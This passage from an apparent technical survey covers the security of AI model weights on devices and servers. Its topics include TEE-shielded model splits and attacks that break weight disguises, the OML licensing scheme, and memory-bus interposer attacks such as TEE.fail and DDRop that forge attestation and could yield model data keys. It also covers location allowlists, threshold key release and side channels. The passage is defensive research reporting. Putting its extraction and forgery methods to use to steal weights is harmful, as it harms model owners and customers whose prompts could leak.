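Holding back part of the model should make a stolen copy harder to repair. On a phone or laptop, a TEE on the main processor is slow at large matrix multiplications. *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a 112-times slowdown from running the whole model there. Most schemes that split the model therefore run the heavy multiplications on an unprotected GPU and keep a small, sensitive part in the TEE.

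*SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a dozen schemes, which differ in the part of the model they protect. DarkneTZ puts the most sensitive layers in the TEE. MirrorNet leaves a degraded model outside the TEE and corrects its answers from inside. NNSplitter moves 0.002% of the weights into protected hardware and alters them in the exposed copy, whose accuracy then drops to 10%. That accuracy was measured on the copy as it is, but a thief could fine-tune it, starting with 99.998% of the weights intact.

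If the TEE hides the whole model, the device's owner can only query it and train an imitation on the answers. *No Privacy Left Outside*, by Zhang, Gong and colleagues (first released in 2023), treats this as a weaker attack, slower and less accurate than reading the weights. A good split of the model between the TEE and unprotected hardware should leave an attacker no better off than if the whole model were hidden. The paper tested several published splits against that standard and found that they fell short.

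*TensorShield* (2025) describes how such an attacker works. The attacker infers the model's architecture from the exposed part and the outputs, then queries the model and trains a substitute on the answers. The substitute starts with the exposed weights. For the hidden layers, the attacker can often start with a public model, because many private models are fine-tuned from public ones and still resemble them closely.

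Much of the problem arises because the owner usually trains the whole model on private data, which affects weights throughout the network, before deciding which weights to hide. Zhang and colleagues reversed this order in a defence called TEESlice. They start with a public model, leave its weights unchanged, and add small slices that learn everything specific to the private task. The slices go into the TEE, and the GPU runs only the public part. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), this gives the same level of protection as hiding the entire model.

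Fine-tuning the exposed part is then no threat, because the attacker could have downloaded that part anyway. But the method protects only what the owner added to a public model. A company that trained a frontier model from scratch has no public part to leave outside.

*TensorShield* works on existing models. It finds the blocks of weights that matter most to an attacker and puts only those in the TEE. Huang and colleagues report protection close to that of putting the whole model in the TEE, at up to 25 times the speed of earlier TEE methods. Finding these blocks took 23 to 85 minutes of measurements on the hardware.

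### Disguising the exposed weights

A language model is often too large for any useful share of it to fit in a phone's TEE. Several schemes therefore disguise all the large matrices before sending them to the GPU. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes how the TEE transforms a layer's weights and gives the GPU only the result. The GPU does the multiplication, and the TEE converts the answer back. The conversion has to take much less computation than the multiplication, or there would be no point in using the GPU.

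That requirement rules out strong encryption and favours simple disguises. The TEE might treat each column of weights as a vector, multiply it by a secret number and shuffle the columns:

disguised weights: W′ = W · D · P

recovered answer: (x · W′) · P<sup>−1</sup> · D<sup>−1</sup> = x · W

where D holds the secret multipliers and P the secret order. Multiplying a vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction. If the private model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, most of its vectors still point in nearly the same directions as the public ones. An attacker can compare the two sets and work out which disguised vector belongs where.

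*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into an attack called ArrowMatch, which recovered private weights from such schemes. The paper also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, in which the TEE changes the directions of the weight vectors by adding a shared secret vector to them before shuffling. According to Huang and colleagues, this made the directions more than 900 times as far apart and improved protection 6.5-fold. ArrowCloak took 46% longer to run than a split without any disguise, and converting answers back in the TEE took about 41% of the total time.

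ArrowCloak lasted a year before *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* broke it in August 2026. The attack exploits a regularity in how ArrowCloak changes the weights. The change is large, but the TEE adds the same vector throughout, so the added matrix has low rank, meaning that a few vectors are enough to describe all of it.

Other schemes have had similar problems. Xiong and colleagues found a statistical weakness in earlier disguises and used it to steal models. Their replacement, LoRO, covers every weight with a mask. A full set of random masks for a 7-billion-parameter model would take up several gigabytes, and a TEE on a small device often has only 128 megabytes, so LoRO builds its masks from a few much smaller matrices. They report that a protected model takes, on average, 1.49 times as long to run as an unprotected one. Copies stolen under earlier defences were at least 3.6 times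 as accurate as those stolen under LoRO.

Some splits also disguise the data they send to the GPU. Before each multiplication, the TEE adds random noise m to the input x and afterwards subtracts the effect of the noise:

(x + m) · W − m · W = x · W

Calculating m · W for fresh noise takes as much work as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid. Some systems therefore compute m · W in advance for a few noise vectors, then combine those vectors in different proportions. Combining the stored products in the same proportions gives the right correction. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines the danger in this shortcut. Every combination of ten stored vectors lies in the same ten-dimensional space, so an attacker who identifies that space can filter the noise out. With enough true inputs and outputs for a layer, the attacker can then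 solve for its weights using ordinary linear algebra.

Most of these schemes reuse a small secret to save time, and the successful attacks have worked by finding the pattern that this reuse leaves. The abstract of *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier schemes into secure ones that are slow, because the GPU and the TEE exchange data so often, and fast ones that are insecure. Wang, Guan and colleagues present their own design as both secure and fast, as others have done with earlier proposals.

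A GPU with its own protected memory removes much of the need to disguise a model's weights. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) analyses the case where the main processor has a trusted execution environment (TEE) but the GPU does not, and notes that confidential GPUs can shrink the exposed area where they are available. Data centres have these GPUs, so disguised weights matter mainly for phones, laptops and older servers.

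Keeping the missing part of the model on the owner's server avoids the limits of the local TEE and lets the owner withdraw access by refusing to run that part. But the device then needs a connection for every answer, and the server needs capacity for every user.

### What OML demands

The letters in *OML* stand for open-access, monetizable and loyal, where "loyal" means that the model gives useful answers only with the owner's permission. Permission applies to a single input. The user sends the owner a short code h(x) calculated from the input x, and the owner can return a token:

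token = σ(h(x), k)

where k is the owner's secret key and σ the function that issues tokens. The code can hide the input itself, so a hospital wouldn't have to reveal a patient's record. The formal definition then sets three limits:

- With a valid token, the answer may differ from the original model's by at most a small amount, ε<sub>utility</sub>.
- With an invalid token, it must differ by more than a larger amount, ε<sub>robust</sub>.
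- The extra computation must stay below a set fraction, ε<sub>overhead</sub>.

The definition also requires security against an attacker who can inspect and change every part of the downloaded model and has seen N authorised answers. This attacker must not be able to build a separate model that answers new inputs well without tokens, or to forge a token for a new input.

If a program checks the token and then runs the model, an attacker can defeat it by deleting the check. The check has to be mixed into the calculation so deeply that removing it destroys the model. *OML* proves that no scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. Another result shows that indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method for hiding how a program works, would make a suitable scheme possible, but nobody can yet apply it to a large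 model.

Authorised answers also teach an attacker how the model behaves. The paper derives a limit on how many the owner can safely allow:

N < c · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε<sup>2</sup>

Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the largest error at which a copy still counts as a success for the attacker, δ is the chance that the attacker misses that target, and c is a constant. If the owner worries only about copies with half the error, the limit is four times as high, though a popular product might still exceed it.

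The paper compares several ways of building such a model. Software obfuscation adds little computation but has no proof of security. Homomorphic encryption has one, but requires 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) fall between the two. The paper rules them out for large models on the grounds that GPUs with this protection were not on sale, although NVIDIA's H100 already offered it.

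The version they actually built, OML 1.0, does not block anyone. The owner trains the model to give secret answers to secret questions, and companies that host it promise to report every use and put down a deposit. Inspectors send the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the secret answer but has not reported the query, the company loses its deposit. For a host that fails to report a fraction α of its queries, the chance of escaping n such tests is

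(1 − α)<sup>n</sup>

A company that hides a tenth of its use has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold around a thousand secret questions with almost no loss of performance, and at least half of them generally survived ordinary fine-tuning. In a talk on *OML*, co-author Zerui Cheng says that the tests miss private use and that the owner cannot withdraw access once a host has the model. OML 1.0 therefore provides evidence for enforcing a licence but does not achieve the original aim of a model that fails without permission.

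### What happens on phones

Phone apps have shipped AI models to users for years, and an attacker can install an app on their own phone and examine it for as long as they like. *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a 2021 study, showed that extracting a model this way could take little skill. It introduced one tool that searched app packages for model files by their names and typical contents, and another that waited for an app to decrypt its model and then copied it from memory. Encrypting the file defeated the first tool but not the second.

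More recent work suggests that many apps are still open to this. Huang and colleagues describe THEMIS, a tool that adds ownership marks to models in finished apps. To do so, it has to extract a model, make its weights editable and change them. It succeeded with 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81%) and failed with apps that resisted repackaging or used unfamiliar decryption methods. The result also means that an outsider could obtain and alter the models in those 327 apps.

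Protection within an app helps only partly. DynaMO mixes up a model's operations and transforms its weights. It left attackers able to extract 53% of the weights, down from about 99%, and increased memory use by 28%. MMGuard ties a model to one app with a key derived from the app's signature. It worked automatically on 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to their startup time. Huang and colleagues note that the code for these checks runs on the user's phone, where an attacker can study and modify it.

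A TEE that can use the phone's AI chip offers a better defence. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) runs a whole language model in Arm's TrustZone. It restores the weights in stages while the model is already working, and enlarges the protected memory only as needed. According to Huang and colleagues' review, the first word took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear than without protection, and later words took 1.3% to 4.9% longer.

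These figures undermine the main reason for splitting a model. The 112-fold slowdown applies to a TEE that does all the arithmetic itself, whereas *TZ-LLM* gives the TEE safe access to the neural processor. If phone makers adopted such a design, they could hide every weight with modest overhead, leaving no exposed part to fine-tune. But an app developer cannot make this change alone because it involves the phone's system software. Huang and colleagues find that no widely adopted system yet gives developers an easy way to run models in a phone's TEE.

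### Weights built into the chip

LLA puts a small part of the model's calculation into a circuit. A chip designer could go further and build all the weights into the chip, as fixed wiring or read-only memory. The operator would then have no weight file to copy and no data key to steal. An attacker also couldn't fine-tune the model, because they would have no editable weights.

The weights would still exist in readable form elsewhere. The owner keeps the original, and the factory needs a chip layout from which someone could work out every weight. An attacker with a laboratory might also open a finished chip and read the weights from its structure. This would be a large job, because an 8-billion-parameter model at four bits per weight contains 32 billion bits. But the reading might not have to be perfect, since neural networks often tolerate small errors. One successful reading would produce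 an ordinary file that runs anywhere.

Permanent weights also make the model impossible to correct. If the owner discovers a dangerous flaw, the only complete remedy is to replace the chip, whereas a model on a general-purpose accelerator needs only a new download. A stolen or resold chip works for whoever has it, unless the designer adds a separate circuit that requires a lease.

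## How have keys been taken out of trusted hardware?

Most of the schemes for servers depend on a chip that can hide two keys from its owner: the data key it has received and the attestation key it signs with. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that break this assumption on ordinary servers. All four target the connection between the processor and its memory. The researchers used custom circuit boards, the cheapest of which cost less than €50.

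### Why the ciphertext repeats

A server keeps most of its working data in memory modules outside the processor, connected to it by a set of wires called the memory bus. A TEE's data crosses the bus encrypted. Someone who can open the case can fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer only reads the signals on the bus, while an active one also changes what reaches the memory.

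Current server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. In simplified form, the processor calculates

ciphertext = E(K, address, data)

where K is a memory encryption key that stays inside the chip. Including the address makes the same data look different in different places. But if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times.

If a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an observer sees one of two ciphertexts each time. Once the observer learns what one of them means, they can read the whole sequence without learning K or breaking the cipher. Intel describes the result as a dictionary from ciphertext to plain text, which works for data with few possible values. A complete 32-byte key has far too many possible values, but software that signs messages often works through its secret key a few bits at a time, and each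 step has only a handful of possible results.

Model weights are a less convenient target because the cipher works on blocks of 16 bytes. Each block can hold eight 16-bit weights and have up to 2<sup>128</sup> values, so an attacker on the memory bus would probably look for keys instead.

Server memory encryption also lacks freshness, meaning the processor cannot check whether the data it reads back is the latest version. Old ciphertext still decrypts to valid data, which allows small-scale rollback.

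Intel's earlier SGX for PCs encrypted data differently on every write, so it resisted these attacks. Chip makers gave up that protection to cover more memory. The change raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, according to Chuang, Seto and colleagues in *TEE.fail*. Under the old limit, protected memory could have held little more than 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to 38 GB.

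The older approach has a high overhead because the processor has to keep track of every block it has written. With an 8-byte counter for each 64-byte block, for example, 1 TB of memory would need 125 GB of counters. These would not fit on the chip, so they would have to be stored in the same exposed memory, and the processor would need to protect and check them too.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues announced an attack on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for watching a server's memory bus at around $170,000. They built their equipment for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tools that a hobbyist might own. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and an operator with the machine on its own premises already has both.

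The team tested Intel's 5th-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 server processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected too.

On Intel's processors, the researchers needed to observe only one signature to recover the provisioning certification key, which vouches for the attestation keys created on a machine. One Intel program holds this key for both SGX and TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, so stealing it undermines both. The machines were fully updated and had the highest trust status that Intel's attestation system gives. With the stolen key, the team could certify its own attestation keys and sign any statement on a computer with no TEE.

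Chuang and colleagues then tried this against software already in use, including dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in confidential virtual machines. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU workloads without TEE protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation. The applications they broke this way included a front end for a language model. They did not have to extract anything from an NVIDIA chip, because measured software in the virtual machine has to link the CPU to the right GPU, and a forged CPU attestation can falsely show that this software is running.

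The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose machines share one master key and keep it inside SGX. They took a private key from one machine's protected program and used it to obtain the master key. They did not touch the programs that produce attestations, so better protection for those programs would not have stopped them. A model that runs on many servers is similarly exposed, because each server has to receive a key that decrypts the same weights.

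On AMD's processors, the team recovered signing keys that a program was using inside a confidential virtual machine, rather than the chip's own attestation key. The newest AMD chips can stop the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of protected memory, which closes an earlier software route to the same information. However, an interposer reads the ciphertext directly from the wires.

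### Related attacks

| Attack | Published | Memory | Targets | Cost of equipment | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory |
| WireTap | October 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | The attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and keys in use on AMD |
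| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX, protected memory and false measurements |

(SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines.)

WireTap, a forerunner of TEE.fail, also came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack used a passive interposer on servers with older DDR4 memory. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a key stolen this way lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running the code unprotected.

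Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses an active interposer to make two memory addresses point to the same location. According to Intel, this gave the researchers access to everything SGX protects, including attestation keys. AMD added a startup check for such duplicate addresses after a similar attack in 2024, but Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM evades it. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace, so a model owner could not count on detecting it afterwards.

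DDR5 blocks the method that Battering RAM used. DDRop gets around this by stopping new data from reaching the memory, so the processor keeps using old data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, say that an attacker can install the DDRop device in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack through software. On Intel TDX, they read the memory of another customer's virtual machine. They also made their own virtual machine report the measurement of an approved program. The genuine chip signed this false report, so they did not need to steal an attestation key. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

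Some forgeries do not require physical access. The attack on AMD's Milan chips described earlier used only software, and *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack, in which a malicious hypervisor can produce valid attestation reports for SEV-SNP.

### From a forged attestation to the weights

An operator who has extracted the certification key from one Intel server can get a model's data key from an honest broker, much as an attacker with a Milan chip's root secret can. The forged evidence passes every check on the machine, and Intel has not revoked the certificate, because nobody has reported a theft. The policy also has to permit the requester, and a paying customer meets that condition. The broker therefore encrypts the data key for an ordinary computer, where the operator can decrypt it and then the weights. (An outsider would also need a customer's credentials.)

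The broker's records show a normal launch. The lease has no effect either, because the program that should enforce it never runs.

If the policy accepts any genuine chip of an approved type, an attacker can buy a server of that type and attack it at home, without going near the servers that normally run the model. A cloud company may guard all its machines perfectly and still not protect the weights, because the broker cannot distinguish the attacker's server from the company's. Encrypting each customer's copy with a separate data key does not help, since every copy contains the same weights.

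Chuang and colleagues do not report stealing a proprietary model this way, but with dstack they had already forged the CPU evidence and borrowed the GPU evidence, the two things a broker would request from the machine.

### Whose job is physical security?

AMD and Intel consider these attacks outside what their products promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail. In its reply to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel pointed out that it had described the limits of its server memory encryption in 2021. Against someone with physical access, the encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel therefore did not plan to enter the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws, and its later announcement on TEE.fail left that position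 unchanged. SC Media reports that both companies gave much the same answer to DDRop.

Asad and colleagues defend this position. A cloud company usually both houses the server and runs its hypervisor. AMD's design protects against the company's hypervisor but relies on the company to keep the server physically secure. In their view, the new attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

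The distinction makes sense in a large cloud. A hacker who takes over the hypervisor remotely still cannot fit a circuit board under a memory module. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. It also puts the time needed for TEE.fail at 15 minutes, so the guards have to prevent even a brief visit by an attacker.

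The researchers answer that many people use TEEs because they do not trust whoever has the machine. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that anyone can join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that even in a guarded data centre, a technician might install an interposer, someone might plant one during delivery, or the authorities might compel access. TEE.fail is also one of the simple physical attacks that the Confidential Computing Consortium expects TEEs to deal with, although finding the key in the recorded signals takes considerable skill.

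The chip makers' position is reasonable for a model owner who rents servers from a major cloud company and worries mainly about hackers and administrators. It is much less useful for an owner who sends encrypted weights to a customer's own server room, because the protection is supposed to restrain that customer.

### Lists of known chips

An attestation shows what software is running but not where, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, point out. Several remedies therefore add a condition to the release rule:

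release the key ⇔ all the earlier conditions ∧ the chip is in a trusted place

The simplest way to check this is an allowlist. Intel, AMD and Arm give each processor a unique identifier, which appears in its certificate or its signed report. The broker releases the data key only to processors whose identifiers are on the list. This works even if the attacker has an attestation key, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. Someone who has broken a server at home can fake any measurement, but only under that chip's identifier.

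Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are adopting allowlists or location checks. Intel tells anyone relying on attestations to understand how well the platform is physically protected, and says owners can show which platforms they control by identifying their certificates.

With an allowlist, the model owner no longer has to trust every chip of an approved type, but does have to trust the people who guard the listed chips. A company that runs a model on 200 of its own servers can compile the list when it installs them and update it after each replacement, but a company that rents capacity may not know in advance which chips it will get. On AMD servers, the alternative attestation key helps somewhat. It hides the chip's identity, but AMD issues these keys only for registered cloud companies, and the certificate shows which company the report came from. The model owner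 then has to trust that company to guard all its machines.

### Proof that a machine is in a data centre

Rezabek and colleagues use evidence from both the cloud company and the chip maker. Their design, Data Center Execution Assurance, relies on a TPM in the server, or a virtual one that the cloud company provides. The company certifies the TPM's identity. The TPM and the TEE each keep a record of the software that the virtual machine loaded. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the records to link the protected virtual machine to a physical server in that company's data centre.

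The link has to withstand an attacker who combines reports from different machines, such as a TEE report from a server at home and a TPM report from a rented one. Rezabek and colleagues prove in a formal model that their protocol prevents this, even if the host's software is malicious. They built it on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. It does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures the virtual machine at launch but, unlike TDX, has no registers for measuring software loaded later.

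Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, objects that a TPM adds another component for attackers to break, and cites a 2020 attack on TPM attestation that needed no physical access. Sakurai also points to the delay, since a report takes about 300 milliseconds from a virtual TPM and 550 from a physical chip. This delay hardly matters for a model that takes minutes to load. If the TPM link fails, the model owner still has the ordinary TEE protection.

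The method makes the cloud company a trusted third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business from tampering with its own servers than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for most customers' data but weaker for the weights of a leading AI model, since some of the largest cloud companies develop competing models. The company's incentive not to tamper also gives no protection if a government orders it to cooperate.

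The similarly named Proof of Cloud Alliance instead has several independent organisations jointly maintain a signed public registry that matches chip identifiers to physical locations, according to Sakurai. Adding a record requires a majority vote, and existing records cannot be changed or removed. To register a machine, members may have to inspect it in person and fit radio tags that reveal tampering. The model owner can then rely on several organisations checking one another rather than on one cloud company, but registration takes more work.

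### An organisation's endorsement

TEE Anchor, which Sakurai's company Acompany published in September 2026, lets any organisation vouch for its own machines. The organisation reads a chip's identifier from evidence that the chip maker has signed, then puts the identifier in a certificate and signs it with its own key. During attestation, the verifier makes all the usual checks and also confirms that the identifier in the certificate matches the one in the chip's evidence, so an attacker who copies a certificate from a guarded server can't use it with a different chip.

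A broker using TEE Anchor decides which organisations to trust, so it doesn't need the record of every chip that an allowlist requires. Each trusted organisation can add machines without asking, and can revoke a certificate itself when it sells a machine or suspects an attack, instead of waiting for Intel or AMD to act.

The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds for Intel TDX and 5.5 for SGX in Sakurai's tests. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm chips, although the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware was available. Intel's scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, works in much the same way but only for Intel chips.

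The model owner here trusts the organisation's locks, staff and suppliers. Sakurai excludes hardware that was tampered with before delivery and attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. Tampering before delivery matters because an attacker could extract a key from a server and then sell the server. Once the new owner had certified the chip, the attacker could use the old key to pass as a guarded machine. Sakurai suggests resetting the relevant keys when installing a machine, which Intel's chips allow. A certificate also does not show whether the machine has moved since the organisation signed it, so somebody has to notice if the machine leaves the building.

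The endorsement is also less useful if whoever gives it is not independent. A bank can truthfully certify that a server is in its own locked server room, but this doesn't help a model owner who fears that the bank itself will copy the weights, because the bank has access to the room. The owner could instead require a data centre run by someone else, though the bank might object to sending its records there.

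None of these location checks stops a software-only forgery. An intruder who exploited a flaw like the one in *Mior* over the network would be attacking a machine that really was in a guarded data centre and had a valid identifier and certificate.

### Changing the memory encryption

With better memory encryption, the model owner could again trust the chip itself, wherever it was. The processor would have to produce different ciphertext each time it wrote the same data and detect when the memory returned an old version. It would have to do both across a terabyte of memory without slowing the server too much, which Chuang and colleagues say needs more research. Intel has indicated that microcode updates can't change the encryption engine in existing processors, so a fix would require new chips.

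Some recent Xeon processors have an optional mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check to memory. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. It is unlikely to stop a passive interposer, which makes no changes for the check to detect. Even with this mode on, DDRop could forge the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine. The researchers demonstrated stealing another virtual machine's memory only in the default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

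As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel's next Xeon generation, Diamond Rapids, will be the last to support SGX. Intel also plans better attestation for TDX but has given no dates. TDX depends on an SGX program to certify its attestation keys, so chips after Diamond Rapids will need another method. Intel could use the change to keep those keys out of main memory. The results on AMD suggest that this would not be enough, because the TEE.fail team still found keys in memory that programs were using.

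TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes physical protection for a family of adaptive chips, which customers can reconfigure for uses such as defence systems and network equipment. A second piece of silicon covers the back of each chip and prevents the chip from starting if someone tampers with or removes the cover. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. The cover guards against attackers who read the chip through its back with infrared light, whereas the attacks on server TEEs use the wires to the memory.

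## How can a model leak while the hardware holds?

An attacker who cannot break the chip can still target the approved software, the people who control the data key, or the model's answers. NVIDIA lists six things that its architecture for confidential virtual machines does not protect against: a malicious guest image from the model provider, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs customers' requests, a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, side channels, and physical attack. NVIDIA's Kubernetes edition repeats the list.

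The malicious image and the logging mainly endanger the customer's data, because the model owner builds the image and already has the weights. Physical attacks such as TEE.fail break the hardware. Vulnerable code, a compromised administrator and side channels can expose the weights even when the chip works as designed. NVIDIA's list omits copying a model through its answers, which requires no flaw.

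### Approved code with a flaw

Attestation identifies the code a machine has loaded, but someone must judge whether that code is safe before approving its measurement. The security blog Unmitigated Risk describes the same limit in TPMs, which could show what software a machine had booted but not whether that software was good.

A measurement also covers the software only as it was when it loaded. If an attacker later takes over the running inference server through a flaw in its request handling, the recorded values stay the same and the next lease renewal still succeeds.

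*RealmEye* (2026), a paper on inspecting confidential virtual machines on Arm processors, describes an intruder who gets into one through a network-facing vulnerability or a compromised software supplier. The intruder can install a rootkit, software that hides their presence, and then copy the weights out or tamper with the model's answers. The TEE makes this harder to notice because it keeps both the host's administrator and the host's security tools out of the virtual machine.

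Supply-chain attacks on AI software already happen. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, cites a March 2026 case in which a compromised Python package with 97 million downloads a month intercepted credentials for AI services. Sharif does not say that the package ran inside a TEE. But if a model owner had built it into a guest image, the owner would have calculated the expected measurement from the compromised image and approved it, and the key broker would have released the data key as normal. Attestation detects changes to the approved image, so it would not have detected a package that was already in it.

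If the program doesn't erase the data key after loading the model, an operator who already has the encrypted file needs to take only the key. Otherwise, the intruder has to move the weights themselves. If the server could send out only 1 megabyte per second, a generous limit for text, moving Kimi K3's 1.4 TB would take 16 days. This limit helps against an outside hacker if the operator's network enforces it, but an operator who is the intruder can lift it.

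### Splitting the authority to release a key

NVIDIA trusts the key-release authority to enforce the policy correctly, and by default gives it no administrative control over the host or the virtual machine. This separation stops server operators from approving their own software, but a dishonest administrator at the key-release authority could still add a malicious program to the approved list.

The model owner can require several people to agree to such a change. In a k-of-n scheme, n people each hold a share of the authority, and any k of them can act together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret like this in 1979. For a 2-of-3 scheme, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives a different point on the line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 4. Every result is reduced to its remainder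 after division by 11:

share(x) = (7 + 4x) mod 11

share(1) = 0, share(2) = 4, share(3) = 8

Two points determine a line, so any two people can work out its value at x = 0, which is 7. One person alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through that person's point could have any of the 11 possible secrets as its value at x = 0. Real systems use far larger numbers, and curves instead of lines when k is more than 2.

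Suppose five administrators each have a 1% chance per year of turning dishonest or losing their credentials to a hacker, and these events are independent.

if any one can act alone: 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup> ≈ 4.9%

if any three must agree: about 10 × 0.01<sup>3</sup> = 0.001%

There are ten ways to choose three administrators from five. A higher threshold makes honest work harder. If each administrator is unreachable 10% of the time, at least three of the five are available 99.1% of the time, but all five are available only 59%.

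If all five administrators sign in through the same company login system, an intruder who takes over that system controls all five shares. To be independent, the administrators need separate devices and credentials, and ideally should not all report to the same manager.

Servers restart at night and request the key automatically, so three people can't be asked to approve every release. The group should instead approve changes to the policy, such as a new measurement or a new recipient. Splitting the data key itself is also risky, because whoever controls the computer where the holders combine their shares gets the whole key. It is safer to keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware that accepts a policy change only with k signatures. Sharif similarly recommends combining secure hardware with multi-party key ceremonies, in which several people take part in handling a key, to protect the root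 key of a scheme that signs models' outputs.

The group also has to examine what it approves. If three people sign off on a measurement without reviewing the program, the insider who built the program has as much power as before.

### What the host can observe

A side channel reveals information through the effects of a calculation, such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory accesses. A TEE hides the contents of memory, but the host still allocates that memory and controls when the protected program runs. This lets the host learn a lot about which parts of memory the program uses and when.

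Neural networks leak less than one might expect, because ordinary matrix multiplication performs the same steps in the same order whatever the weights are. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gets around this on AMD's SEV by using the repeating ciphertext that also makes TEE.fail possible. The host records each time a program writes to an address and the encrypted contents stay the same. This happens often in neural networks. ReLU, for instance, produces many zeros, so a program may write zero to the same address many times.

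The researchers trained a second network to turn a record of these repeats into weights for a substitute model. The attacker needed to know only the type of input and task. For a model that chooses between two categories, observing one run was enough. Across more than 8,000 sets of generated weights, the substitutes were 77% to 97% accurate.

The generated weights differed from the originals but did the same job, and they gave the attacker a head start on a better copy. An attacker who started from them and trained on the victim model's answers could match the victim using about 15% as many queries as it had training examples, compared with at least 80% when starting from scratch.

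Most of the models attacked were image classifiers with two to ten categories, and it is far easier to produce a substitute for one of these than for a large language model. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to intermediate results before they reach memory, so that fewer values repeat. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) say in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that a microcode patch can also mitigate the leak. The newest AMD chips can stop the host from reading the ciphertext.

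Later attacks on Intel's SGX recovered other parts of a model. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) used partial records of memory accesses to recover every weight in a network's first layer, with an average error below 1%. Park and colleagues interrupted the protected program after each instruction, timed it, and used the timings to work out the model's architecture, including the number and types of its layers. Their accuracy was 93.6% to 97.3%, depending on the software library. They did not recover the weights, but an attacker usually needs to know the architecture before trying to recover them. Their attack requires control of the host's software but no physical access.

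Attackers who have the device can also measure its power consumption, an old method for stealing cryptographic keys. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, asked whether it could recover a whole trained network from a device such as a camera or a drone. They simulated an attacker with perfect measurements and counted how many it needed for a working copy:

| Target | Noise-free measurements |
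|---|---|
| Key for the AES cipher | Fewer than 10 |
| Image network with 8 layers | 5,000 |
| VGG-11, with 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, with 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

Recovering the exact weights took far more measurements than making a working copy. With realistic noise, the first layer alone needed over ten million.

Rounding is one reason weights are hard to recover. Between 8 and 16, the numbers that a common 16-bit format can represent are about 0.0078 apart. If a running total is 8 and the chip adds either 0.001 or 0.003, the stored result is 8 in both cases, so the attacker cannot tell which weight the chip used. Deeper layers are even harder to recover because the data passing through them varies less. Qaiss and colleagues consider full recovery under realistic conditions an open problem, and ResNet-18 is much smaller than a modern language model.

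Recent attacks on language models in confidential virtual machines have taken the customer's text instead of the weights. In *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026), the host monitors memory accesses in an Intel TDX virtual machine. Unmitigated Risk reports that the attack reconstructed users' prompts word for word from the accesses made while software split the text into tokens.

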